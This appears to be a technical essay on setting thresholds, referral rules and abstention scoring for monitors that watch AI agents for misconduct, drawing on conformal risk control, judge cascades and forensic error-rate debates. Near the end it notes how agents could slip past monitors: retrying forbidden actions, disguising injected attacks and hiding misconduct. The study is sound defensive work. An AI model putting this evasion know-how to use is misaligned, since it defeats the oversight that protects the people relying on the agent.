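Some prompts state how many cases people can review. In *Back to Basics*, the simplest monitor reads all of an agent's actions in one pass, using a prompt from the MonitoringBench benchmark. The prompt states, "You have a 1% audit budget," and explains that people will check only the top 1% of scores. It warns that missed attacks succeed and false alarms use up the budget, and it instructs the monitor to avoid both paranoia and giving everything a moderate score.

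Nobody knows whether stating the budget changed the scores. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested six sets of variations on their two-stage monitor, but none added, removed or changed the budget. They also set the threshold themselves, at a 5% false alarm rate, so the 1% in the prompt wasn't used to decide which cases counted as flagged.

Stating the review budget may not help much. A monitor reads one transcript at a time and can't tell whether that transcript belongs in the top 1%. If stating the budget only lowers every score by ten points, the ranking stays the same and people review the same cases. Moon found that small models barely reacted to a stated confidence target, so they may not respond sensibly to a stated budget either. An easy test would be to score the same transcripts with a budget of 1%, a budget of 10% and no stated budget, then compare the scores and the rankings.

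An audit budget of 1% of all cases is different from a 1% false alarm rate. In the earlier example, with 50 guilty logs among 1,000, a 1% audit budget covers ten reviews, so reviewers can find at most a fifth of the guilty logs. A 1% false alarm rate allows nine or ten false alarms and doesn't limit how many guilty logs the monitor can flag.

### Using a threshold on other transcripts

A threshold's false alarm rate can change greatly when the transcripts change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that judges agents' replies by text similarity. The threshold was set so that the guardrail raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies. When the tasks' wording and the format of the source material changed, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. For the first model, the stricter threshold also cut the number of real problems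 caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

Chance can't explain 69 false alarms. If a monitor has a true false alarm rate *f*, it raises no alarms on *n* innocent cases with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 192 cases, this probability falls below 5% once *f* exceeds about 1.6%, so the original test was good evidence of a rate below 1.6% on that kind of reply, but not on other kinds. By the same formula, a team needs about 300 innocent transcripts without an alarm to support a rate below 1%, and about 300,000 for a rate below one in 100,000.

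Thresholds are more reliable when the new transcripts resemble the old ones. Raghav's leak detector, set to flag 5% of harmless calls, flagged 5.5% of calls in new leak-free episodes of the same scenarios. But an episode contains many calls, and 59% of those episodes had at least one flag. A threshold for stopping an agent therefore has to be set for whole episodes. It also matters which episodes are used to set it, because a detector's scores on its training data are a poor guide to its scores on other data. When Raghav set an episode threshold using the detector's training episodes, it flagged 29% of new harmless episodes instead of the intended 5%.

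Changing the monitor can also shift its scores. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) recalibrates security detectors on harmless samples after each update so that a given score keeps the same false alarm rate. In one test with intended false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, the actual rate differed from the intended rate by at most 2.3% of the intended rate. The method relies on harmless activity changing slowly, which may not be true of AI agents, whose ordinary work changes whenever they get new tools or tasks.

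A team can reasonably trust a threshold on new transcripts if it set the threshold with the same monitor and prompt, on separate innocent transcripts from the same tasks, with similar length and the same records visible. If any of these changes, the team needs to measure the false alarm rate again. Innocent transcripts can't show how much misconduct the monitor misses, so the team also needs known cases of misconduct from the new setting.

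## Deciding when to flag, clear or refer

A single threshold sorts logs into two groups, flagged and cleared. With two thresholds, a team can clear the logs that score low, flag those that score high and refer the ones in between. Where to set each threshold depends on how much harm mistakes cause and how much effort a review takes.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when a pattern recognition system should refuse to classify an input comes from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for a refusal. If the system's best answer is right with probability *q*, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − *q*. The system should therefore answer when *q* is above 1 − *c* and refuse otherwise. Kalai and colleagues' confidence target *t* follows the same arithmetic, with *t* = 1 − *c*.

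A monitor that puts the probability of misconduct at *p* should flag when *p* is above 1 − *c*, clear when *p* is below *c*, and refuse in between, where *c* is the penalty for a refusal as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If a refusal is penalized a fifth as much as an error, the monitor flags above 80% and clears below 20%. If it is penalized more than half as much, the monitor should never refuse, because the likelier of two verdicts is right at least half the time.

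### Different costs for misses and false accusations

In this form, Chow's rule weights both kinds of error equally. Missing an agent that is deleting customer records is usually far worse than blocking a harmless agent. Let *M*, *F* and *R* be the losses from a miss, a false accusation and a review, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. Flagging here means acting on the monitor's verdict without a review.

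| Action | Cost if innocent | Cost if guilty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | *M* | *pM* |
| Flag | *F* | 0 | (1 − *p*)*F* |
| Refer | *R* | *R* | *R* |

Clearing is cheaper than referring when *pM* < *R*, so the monitor should clear when *p* < *R*/*M*. Flagging is cheaper than referring when (1 − *p*)*F* < *R*, so it should flag when *p* > 1 − *R*/*F*. There is room for referral between the two only if *R*/*M* < 1 − *R*/*F*, or

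*R*/*M* + *R*/*F* < 1.

With *M* = 100, *F* = 10 and *R* = 2, the sum is 0.22, so referral is worthwhile. The monitor clears when *p* is below 2%, flags when it is above 80% and refers everything else. Without referral, it would flag whenever (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which gives a single threshold of *F*/(*F* + *M*), or about 9%.

At a probability of 60%, the refund log has an expected loss of 60 if cleared, 4 if flagged and 2 if referred, so referral is the best choice. Checking the ticket system would then move the probability to 97% or 5%. At 97%, the team should flag the case. At 5%, it still shouldn't close the case without a further check, because clearing it has an expected loss of 5 and another review has a loss of 2.

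With these values, a monitor would refer many logs. If 5% of logs contain misconduct, even a log with no evidence either way falls in the referral range. A team that can't review so many can raise *R* until it has time to review all the referrals. At *R* = 5 the thresholds move to 5% and 50%, and at about *R* = 9 they meet and the monitor stops referring logs.

### Thresholds when the probabilities are wrong

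*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of each threshold a case falls on, so the monitor doesn't need an exact probability. With a flagging threshold of 80%, estimates of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The 2% clearing threshold is harder to apply because the monitor has to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and models that express probabilities in only a few round numbers may not be able to.

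*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also warns against using Chow's rule with confidence scores estimated from data, because those scores are inexact. The monitor that scored eight innocent logs at 40 or 70 and two guilty ones at 90 is an example. Its ranking was perfect, and a single threshold at 80 would have separated the two groups without penalty. With thresholds of 2 and 80, it would refer all eight innocent logs, for a total penalty of 16.

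One remedy is to choose the thresholds from labelled cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method based on the ROC curve, which plots the share of guilty cases caught against the share of innocent ones flagged at every possible threshold. The method picks the two points on the curve that minimise total loss, and earlier studies found that it beat Chow's rule on real data. It needs only a good ranking of cases and enough labelled ones to draw the curve.

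### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers miss a share *u* of the guilty cases they see and wrongly accuse a share *v* of the innocent ones. A referral then costs

*R* + *puM* + (1 − *p*)*vF*.

Comparing this with the other two costs gives new thresholds. The monitor should clear when

*p* < (*R* + *vF*) / [(1 − *u*)*M* + *vF*]

and flag when

*p* > [(1 − *v*)*F* − *R*] / [(1 − *v*)*F* + *uM*].

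If reviewers miss 10% of guilty cases and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent agents, the clearing threshold rises only from 2% to 2.8%, but the flagging threshold falls from 80% to 38%. It falls mainly because a review might now clear a guilty agent, which costs 100. The refund log would now cost 8.2 to refer and 4 to flag, so the team should flag it without a review.

That conclusion depends heavily on how much harm a false accusation does. If a flag leads to something worse than a short delay and *F* is 50, the flagging threshold returns to 79% and the refund log goes back to a reviewer. Teams that skip reviews for likely cases should therefore keep the consequences of a flag small and easy to reverse.

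These formulas still assume that reviewers are equally good at every case, an assumption that learning to defer drops. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a method in which a model learns to answer or pass the case to an expert, and adapts to that expert's strengths. The training data contain both the expert's answers and the right ones, so the model can learn where the expert tends to fail.

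Suppose a monitor estimates a 50% chance of misconduct in each of two logs. The reviewer can check the first against a ticket but often misreads the kind of database code in the second. Under Chow's rule, the monitor would refer both, while a system trained to defer might refer only the first. Training that system would require many past reviews of cases where the truth later became known, including cases of actual misconduct. It would also need retraining whenever the reviewers or their workload changed.

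### Risk-coverage curves

A team may prefer to measure how many errors remain at each level of referral. Coverage is the share of cases on which the monitor gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a monitor's overall performance with a risk-coverage curve, which shows the selective risk at every level of coverage.

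The curve plots error rate against coverage for *n* labelled cases, sorted from most to least confident. For each *i* from 1 to *n*, the point at coverage *i*/*n* shows the error rate of the *i* most confident verdicts. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates, so a smaller area is better. If the monitor's confidence is informative, the error rate falls as coverage shrinks, whereas abstaining at random would leave it unchanged on average.

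Şenol also tested confidence thresholds below 0.9, which gives some real points on the curve.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage (%) | Errors among answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 100 | 13.1 |
| 0.5 | 94.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 93.7 | 11.2 |
| 0.9 | 87.6 | 10.3 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changed almost nothing, probably because few confidence scores fell in that range. Reducing coverage from 100% to 87.6% cut the error rate by only about a fifth.

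A single curve of error rate against coverage is not enough to evaluate a monitor. If 5% of logs contain misconduct, a monitor that clears every log has full coverage and an error rate of only 5%, but it catches no misconduct. A team needs separate curves for flags and clearances, or for guilty and innocent cases.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

A point on a curve is only an estimate, and a threshold that looks good on a few hundred cases may do worse on the next few hundred. Conformal risk control, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced, builds in an allowance for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied it to monitors that watch a model's output as it appears. A separate model, the verifier, scores the output for safety after every step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold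 *λ*. To keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit *ε*:

1. Collect *n* safe runs that played no part in building the monitor and that come from the same kind of work it will watch.
2. Run the verifier on each of them and record its lowest score.
3. For each candidate *λ*, count the safe runs that would have set off an alarm. Call this number *k*.
4. Choose the highest *λ* for which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

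With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the rule allows four false alarms, since (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%. If the runs are ranked by their lowest scores and there are no ties, a new safe run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and it sets off a false alarm only if it is in the bottom five. If the number of safe runs, *n*, is below 19, no useful threshold can meet a 5% limit, because 1/(*n* + 1) is more than 5%.

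The guarantee doesn't require the verifier to be good or its scores to be calibrated probabilities. It also covers whole runs, whereas Raghav's leak detector had a per-call limit, which led to false flags in most harmless episodes.

But the limit holds only on average over all the sets of safe runs a team might have collected. With 99 runs and four allowed false alarms, about 44% of teams would have a true rate above 5%, and others would be well below it. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence, an exact calculation allows one false alarm in 99 runs instead of four. This lowers the threshold, so the monitor misses more unsafe runs.

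The same method can limit misses. The team collects unsafe runs, counts the ones that set off no alarm and picks the lowest *λ* that satisfies the rule. A team could set both limits, flagging runs that fall below the first threshold, clearing those that never fall below the second and referring any in between. If the first threshold is higher than the second, a single threshold can meet both limits and no runs need to be referred. Schirmer and colleagues did not test the two limits together.

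The method's guarantee requires the error rate to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. False alarms meet this condition because they can only increase as *λ* rises, but the share of flags that are wrong does not, because it can go up or down. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one fix, which assigns each case the largest loss it would have at the chosen threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but makes the result more cautious.

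### How well the CRC Monitor worked

Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor with e-valuator, a more complicated method that learns how scores develop in successful and failed runs, and accumulates evidence over time. All the monitors used the same verifier scores.

The first test used mathematics problems, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitors had to catch wrong solutions while the models were still writing them. The CRC Monitor kept false alarms within the limit on average. It raised its correct alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than e-valuator, although e-valuator caught somewhat more errors. One version of e-valuator exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

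The verifier's quality mattered more than the choice of method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's scores with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions caught at a limit of 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

Tests on harmful text showed the same thing. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs with a verifier trained for the task. On Anthropic's Red Teaming conversations, where people had tried to provoke harmful replies, the monitors used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and caught less than 80% of harmful outputs, even with a limit of 50%. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that with a 20% limit on those conversations, the CRC Monitor caught 32% and e-valuator caught 54%.

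A monitor that flagged one conversation in five at random would also stay within a 20% limit on false alarms, and it would catch 20% of the harmful conversations. The CRC Monitor catches 32%, which is not much better. If 5% of conversations were harmful and the CRC Monitor raised as many false alarms as the limit allows, only about 8% of its flags would be right. It would still meet the guarantee, which doesn't cover how many harmful conversations the monitor catches.

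None of these tests involved agents that break rules while doing a job, so the results are better evidence for the method of setting thresholds than for its use on misconduct.

### Judges that pass cases to stronger judges

A monitor can refer a case to a stronger model before referring it to a person. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used models to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They started with a cheap model, Mistral-7B, and passed a case to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4, only when the previous model's confidence was too low. If none of the three was confident enough, the system abstained.

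To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted each judge several times, each time to imitate a person whose preferences were shown in examples, and averaged the probabilities it gave. Confidence was low if the simulated people disagreed. For GPT-4, this method roughly halved the calibration error on a set of chatbot answers, from 22 points with ordinary token probabilities to 10.

They then set the thresholds on 500 comparisons that people had already judged. The procedure starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it in steps. At each one, it calculates an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with people, allowing for the small number of cases, and it stops before the bound exceeds the allowed rate. With their settings, agreement should reach the target in at least 90% of repeated trials.

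The table gives results for pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Trials that met the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4 judges when it is at least 90% confident | 89.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4 with a threshold that just met the target on the 500 cases | 57.7 | 47.5 |
| Cascade of three judges with the upper bound | 55.7 | 90.8 |

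The last two rows have nearly the same coverage, but the threshold without a safety margin missed the target in more than half of the trials. The two cheaper models also produced more than half of the cascade's verdicts. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the cascade covered 63.2% of the comparisons, met the target in 91% of trials and used GPT-4 for 17.5% of its verdicts.

There is a lower limit on how much any such system must abstain. Suppose a judge is wrong on a share *μ* of all cases and the target is *α*. Even if it abstained only on cases it would get wrong, it would have to abstain on a share *A* large enough that (*μ* − *A*)/(1 − *A*) ≤ *α*, which gives

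*A* ≥ (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*).

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) recommends working out the minimum abstention rate needed to reach the target before choosing a method. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot comparisons, so to reach 85% agreement it would have to abstain on at least 8% of them. The cascade abstained on 37%. Some of the difference comes from the weaker judges and the safety margin, and some from confidence scores that don't identify the errors perfectly.

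The cases on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of human raters agreed with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases it judged. Reviewers' average accuracy may therefore overstate their accuracy on referred cases, so it is worth measuring the reviewer error rates in the cost formulas on referred cases alone.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge model that checks whether answers to factual questions are correct and can use web search before abstaining. If the judge's uncertainty is above a first threshold, the system searches the web with the question and the judge assesses the answer again using the results. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains. With at most 20% of its verdicts wrong, the small model Qwen3-8B gave verdicts on 7% of one set of questions without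 searching and 82% with searching.

This resembles the refund case, where checking the ticket system takes less effort than asking a person to decide from the existing log. The gain shrinks when the error target is strict. With a 5% target, Qwen3-8B gave no verdicts on that set even with searching. Extra evidence also made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, which the second threshold catches. The formal guarantee covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments picked the best of many pairs using the same data. The error rates still stayed within the targets, and Badshah and colleagues offer a more cautious version that corrects for choosing among many pairs.

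To use either system to detect misconduct, a team would have to set separate limits for misses and false alarms. Both systems limit the overall share of wrong verdicts, so when only 5% of logs contain misconduct, a monitor can meet a 5% limit by clearing every log.

### Restarting a conversation instead of accusing an agent

A monitor can also restart the agents' conversation instead of making an accusation, referring the case or abstaining. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a monitor that does this when an agent is uncertain. They tested it on a detective game in which one agent knows what the culprit looks like, another knows what the suspects look like, and they exchange messages to identify the culprit. The prompts called the culprit a "winner" and the accusation an "award" because the agents often struggled when the task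 used words like "suspect" and "accuse".

Each time an agent mentions a suspect, the monitor measures how evenly the agent's token probabilities are spread over the alternatives. A simple classifier, trained on 210 games with known outcomes, estimates the chance of success from this spread and the number of turns so far. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the game restarts, up to a fixed number of times.

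With Qwen-2.5-72B, two restarts per agent raised the success rate from 59.8% to 72.2% and lengthened the average game from 24 turns to 42. One restart gave a 70.1% success rate in 32 turns. The best comparison method took 34 turns and reached 62.5%, so extra turns alone don't explain the gain. Resetting only the uncertain agent's step didn't help, which suggests the messages already exchanged were often the problem.

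Barbi and colleagues read 50 cases from runs with another model, Llama-3.1-70B, in which the monitor had stepped in. In 48% an agent had shared false information, and in another 28% an agent was repeating itself, had lost track of its role or had forgotten a fact. They found nothing wrong in the remaining 24%. Such a false alarm uses up a few turns but doesn't accuse any agent. *F* is therefore small in the formulas, so the monitor can step in at a lower probability.

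The method depends on failing agents being uncertain. That suits agents that are honestly confused, but an agent that has decided to break a rule may show no uncertainty. A restart also can't undo a deleted file. In a second game, about sharing a stock of fish, catches were irreversible, so the monitor could restart only the latest discussion.

### What breaks the guarantees

The guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors on new cases that didn't quite match. The monitors used a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Gao set the threshold on 100 harmless cases so that, with 95% confidence, the false alarm rate would stay below 10%. On new user tasks from the same benchmark, two of the monitors had false alarm rates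 of 18.7% and 20.0%. If the cases had come from the same source, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

Larger changes do more damage. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another, for tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, in settings where the model's ordinary error rate was above the target. With the transferred threshold, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't fix this. Another method correctly approved none of the 16, but it needs the right answer for every case, which a team looking for misconduct can rarely get.

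Some changes don't prevent a system from meeting its targets. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested those thresholds on answers from another, and agreement still reached the target in more than 90% of trials. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, most of the top results had changed, but the error rates stayed within the targets.

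Scarce labels are a more basic obstacle. Gao calculates that a team needs at least 59 independent innocent cases to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5%. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent. Another of Gao's tests, on an agent using business software, had only 23 independent cases, so the procedure set no threshold. The monitor then raised no alarms, which could have been misreported as a false alarm rate of zero.

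A low miss rate is hardest to guarantee when misconduct is rare, because the guarantee requires a sample of guilty cases. If 5% of logs contain misconduct, a team must label about 1,200 random logs to find 59 guilty ones, and at 0.5% it must label about 12,000. Even if a monitor caught all seven runs from Anthropic's search for unauthorized access, the lowest average miss rate a team could guarantee from them would be 1/(7 + 1), or 12.5%. Teams can plant misconduct to get more cases, but the guarantee then covers only misconduct similar to what they planted.

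Strict false alarm limits can also leave a monitor flagging almost nothing. One monitor in Gao's study had an AUROC of 0.92, but with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the malicious instructions.

Adaptive agents and attackers undermine the assumption most directly, because they change the cases in response to the monitor. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) evaluates scores that trace the contents of an agent's tool calls back to an attacker's text. When attackers disguised their words, a score based on exact matches had an AUROC of 0.39, worse than guessing. Comparing short runs of characters instead raised it to 0.70. A threshold set on undisguised attacks let through 4.8% of violations on average and 60% in the worst case.

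An agent can get past a monitor by trying repeatedly, even if it doesn't know how the monitor works. If a monitor misses 20% of forbidden actions and an agent tries three different versions of the same action, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, provided the misses are independent. The labelled cases therefore need to include agents that try again after a refusal. A team can also keep reviewing a small random sample of cleared logs, which provides new labelled cases and may reveal misconduct that agents have learned to hide from the monitor.

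## The designs compared on the same cases

### Scoring a monitor that can abstain

A monitor's abstentions determine which cases count towards its error rate, so that rate means little without the monitor's coverage, the share of cases it answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two question-answering models. One answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%.

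These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. A fair comparison would require adjusting one model's threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

Random abstention is the other thing to compare with. Suppose a model would get a share *e* of all cases wrong if it answered everything. It abstains on a share *A* of the cases, and a share *g* of those abstentions replace a wrong answer. The error rate among the remaining answers is

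(*e* − *Ag*)/(1 − *A*).

If the model abstained at random, *g* would equal *e* and the error rate among its answers would stay at *e*. Wrong answers as a share of all cases would still fall from *e* to *e*(1 − *A*), because the model would give fewer answers. Only a larger fall shows that the model abstained on the right cases.

Training a model to abstain can also reduce its errors without improving its choice of when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared models trained to abstain with a method called TruthRL against the untrained versions, whose answers they withheld when repeated attempts differed in meaning. When both versions answered the same share of factual questions, about 84% of the trained models' abstentions replaced a wrong answer, compared with about 85% of the untrained models'. The trained models made fewer errors because the training had improved their answers.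 If a team retrains a monitor to say "cannot tell" and its errors fall, the reason may be the same.

### A 23-point improvement, mostly from answering less

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) compared a simple monitoring program with random abstention, and the program performed poorly. It watched agents use simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools, and withheld an agent's answer after a second failed tool call or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The program looked for wrong answers, not misconduct, so the result is only indirect evidence about the monitors discussed here.

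With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the program abstained on 33.5% of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random abstention at the same rate would have lowered that share to 37.1% (55.8% × 0.665). So about 19 points of the 23-point drop came from answering fewer tasks, and about 4 from choosing the right ones to skip.

Only the rule about failed calls helped. It caused 139 abstentions, and 85% of them replaced a wrong answer. The rule about unknown numbers caused 62 abstentions, and only 24% of them replaced a wrong answer, far fewer than if the abstentions had been chosen at random. This was partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. On three open models, the program's abstentions were no more accurate than random ones.

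Even the 4 points may not be real. Gurram first scored the answers by comparing them with reference texts, but many of these only described the task ("Event deleted") and didn't contain the right answer. A stricter check compared the agent's tool calls and answers with what the tools should have returned. The program had abstained on 186 of the 475 tasks that this check could score. Without the program, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, compared with about 130 expected in a random 186. Some of this difference is noise, since the agent doesn't always give the same answer twice, but the evidence that the program picked the right tasks to abstain on is gone.

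### Is "inconclusive" an error?

Forensic scientists also disagree about how to score abstentions by firearms examiners. An examiner compares the marks on a bullet or cartridge case from a crime scene with those made by a suspect's gun, and reports an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result. American judges consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit evidence, so how inconclusive results are scored can affect a trial.

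The largest study of examiners, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), was funded by the FBI and found false-positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases in 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners. Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, object that well over 40% of the comparisons were inconclusive. They call it circular to leave these out, because examiners then get credit for doing well on the comparisons they found easy enough to judge. Albright (2022) goes further in *How to make better forensic decisions*, arguing that allowing "inconclusive" makes it impossible to measure how well examiners do on the hard cases.

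In a 2023 proficiency test, examiners had to say whether four bullets came from a particular gun, and none of the bullets did. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports the answers for each bullet. The three harder bullets drew 161 false identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusive results, which can produce three quite different error rates depending on how the inconclusive results are scored.

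| Treatment of inconclusive results | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 161/840 | 19% |
| Left out | 161/433 | 37% |
| Counted as errors | 568/840 | 68% |

The examiners' professional association looked into the false identifications. It found that some examiners had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed, so they had in effect made a forced choice.

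On the other side, *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (2019) argues that "inconclusive" can be defined as precisely as the other two decisions and is just as legitimate. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight articles on the dispute. Dror and Scurich wanted to count an inconclusive result as an error when the evidence was good enough for a conclusion, as judged by a panel of experts or by consensus. Arkes and Koehler answered that an inconclusive result describes the evidence, so it can't be right or wrong about the source.

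Swofford and colleagues agree with Arkes and Koehler on that point, but add that an inconclusive result can still be inappropriate if the examiner didn't follow the method. They recommend publishing how often examiners gave each of the three answers, separately for items from the same source and items from different sources, instead of an error rate.

The six numbers can show that an inconclusive result is itself evidence. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons. They correctly eliminated 99.1% of the pairs from different guns if inconclusive results are left out, and 63.5% if they are counted. Examiners gave an inconclusive result for 35.9% of the pairs from different guns but only 6.5% of the pairs from the same gun. An inconclusive result was therefore evidence in the suspect's favour, and Guyll and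 colleagues want prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence.

Developers can get the same six numbers for a monitor by testing it on cases where they know the truth. They can also check whether its abstentions were appropriate. For example, "cannot tell" is an appropriate answer on the refund log while the monitor can't see the tickets.

### One thousand invented runs

The numbers in this example are invented. Several agents work together in each of 1,000 runs, and 50 of the runs contain one saboteur. For every run, the monitor has a top suspect and a rough estimate of how strong the evidence is.

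| Evidence looks | Runs with a saboteur | Top suspect is the saboteur | Clean runs | Share of runs with a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Ambiguous | 15 | 8 | 95 | 14% |
| Absent | 5 | 1 | 850 | 0.6% |

If the monitor outputs "cannot tell" whenever the evidence looks ambiguous, it abstains on 30% of the guilty runs and 10% of the clean ones. Unlike the firearms examiners' inconclusive results, its abstentions are a sign of guilt, so clearing those runs automatically would be a mistake.

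As before, the penalty is 100 for a miss, 10 for a false accusation and 2 for a review. Naming the wrong agent in a run with a saboteur counts as both a false accusation and a miss. Reviewers always find out whether there was a saboteur and who it was.

| Design | False accusations | Misses | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name someone | 961 | 11 | 0 | 10,710 |
| Name someone if the evidence is clear or ambiguous | 107 | 12 | 0 | 2,270 |
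| Name someone if it is clear, abstain if it is ambiguous, nobody reads the abstentions | 5 | 20 | 0 | 2,050 |
| Review only the 50 highest scores | 0 | about 18 | 50 | about 1,895 |
| Name someone if it is clear, refer if it is ambiguous, reviewers read every referral | 5 | 5 | 110 | 770 |

Letting the monitor answer "nobody" brings the biggest improvement. It removes 854 false accusations and adds only one miss, because the monitor rarely picks the right agent when it finds no evidence.

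Adding a "cannot tell" option helps much less if nobody follows up. It prevents another 102 false accusations, a gain of 1,020, but the monitor no longer names the eight saboteurs it had guessed correctly, a loss of 800.

Once reviewers read the 110 ambiguous runs, the total falls from 2,050 to 770. The reviews add 220 but find 15 saboteurs, which subtracts 1,500. Finding three saboteurs would be enough to offset the 220.

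In both designs that abstain on ambiguous evidence, the monitor gives a verdict on 890 runs and gets 10 of them wrong, an error rate of 1.1% at 89% coverage. A team that looked only at these two rates couldn't tell whether it was paying 770 or 2,050.

Reviewing the 50 highest scores is a poor use of the reviewers' time here. Of those reviews, 35 go to the runs with clear evidence, and the monitor is already right about 30 of those runs. The other 15 go to ambiguous runs and find about two saboteurs, assuming the scores don't separate guilty from innocent within that group. If the team acted on the clear cases directly and spent all 50 reviews on ambiguous ones, the total would fall from about 1,895 to about 1,470.

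### How much of the saving comes from the reviewers

The second design in the table names someone in 145 runs. Suppose the team picked 110 of those runs at random for review and acted on the other 35 accusations as they stood. The total would be about 1,150, compared with 2,270 without reviews and 770 when the monitor refers the ambiguous runs. Random referral would therefore achieve about three-quarters of the reduction that the monitor's referrals achieve, so most of the benefit comes from having accurate reviewers.

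Which accusations the monitor withholds matters much more when nobody reviews them. Without review, withholding 110 of the 145 accusations at random would leave only about nine correct ones and cost about 4,340. Withholding the ambiguous ones instead leaves 30 correct accusations and costs 2,050.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they missed 10% of the saboteurs and wrongly accused someone in 5% of the clean runs, the last design's cost would be about 970, still by far the lowest in the table.

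### When the ranking changes

How much harm a false accusation does depends on what a flag leads to, so the next table varies the penalty for false accusations and keeps the other penalties the same.

| Design | False accusation costs 1 | Costs 10 | Costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name someone | 2,061 | 10,710 | 49,150 |
| Name someone if clear or ambiguous | 1,307 | 2,270 | 6,550 |
| Abstain if ambiguous, nobody reads | 2,005 | 2,050 | 2,250 |
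| Review the 50 highest scores | 1,895 | 1,895 | 1,895 |
| Refer if ambiguous, reviewers read all | 725 | 770 | 970 |

When the penalty for a false accusation is 1, guessing on ambiguous evidence has a much lower total penalty than an abstention nobody reads. The totals are equal when the penalty for a false accusation is about 7.8 (800/102), and above that the unread abstention has the lower total. When the penalty is 50, the total for guessing is almost three times as high.

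Referral with a review has the lowest loss in all three columns. It would beat guessing even if false accusations carried no penalty, because the monitor names the wrong agent in 7 of the 15 ambiguous runs that have a saboteur, and the reviewers find the right one.

The base rate can also change the ranking. Suppose only 5 runs in 1,000 contain a saboteur, and the evidence looks clear, ambiguous or absent in the same proportions of guilty and clean runs as before. Then only about 1.5% of the ambiguous runs are guilty, which is below the 2% threshold for clearing a case under the earlier cost formulas. Reading all the ambiguous runs now costs about 305 in total, compared with about 250 for leaving them unread.

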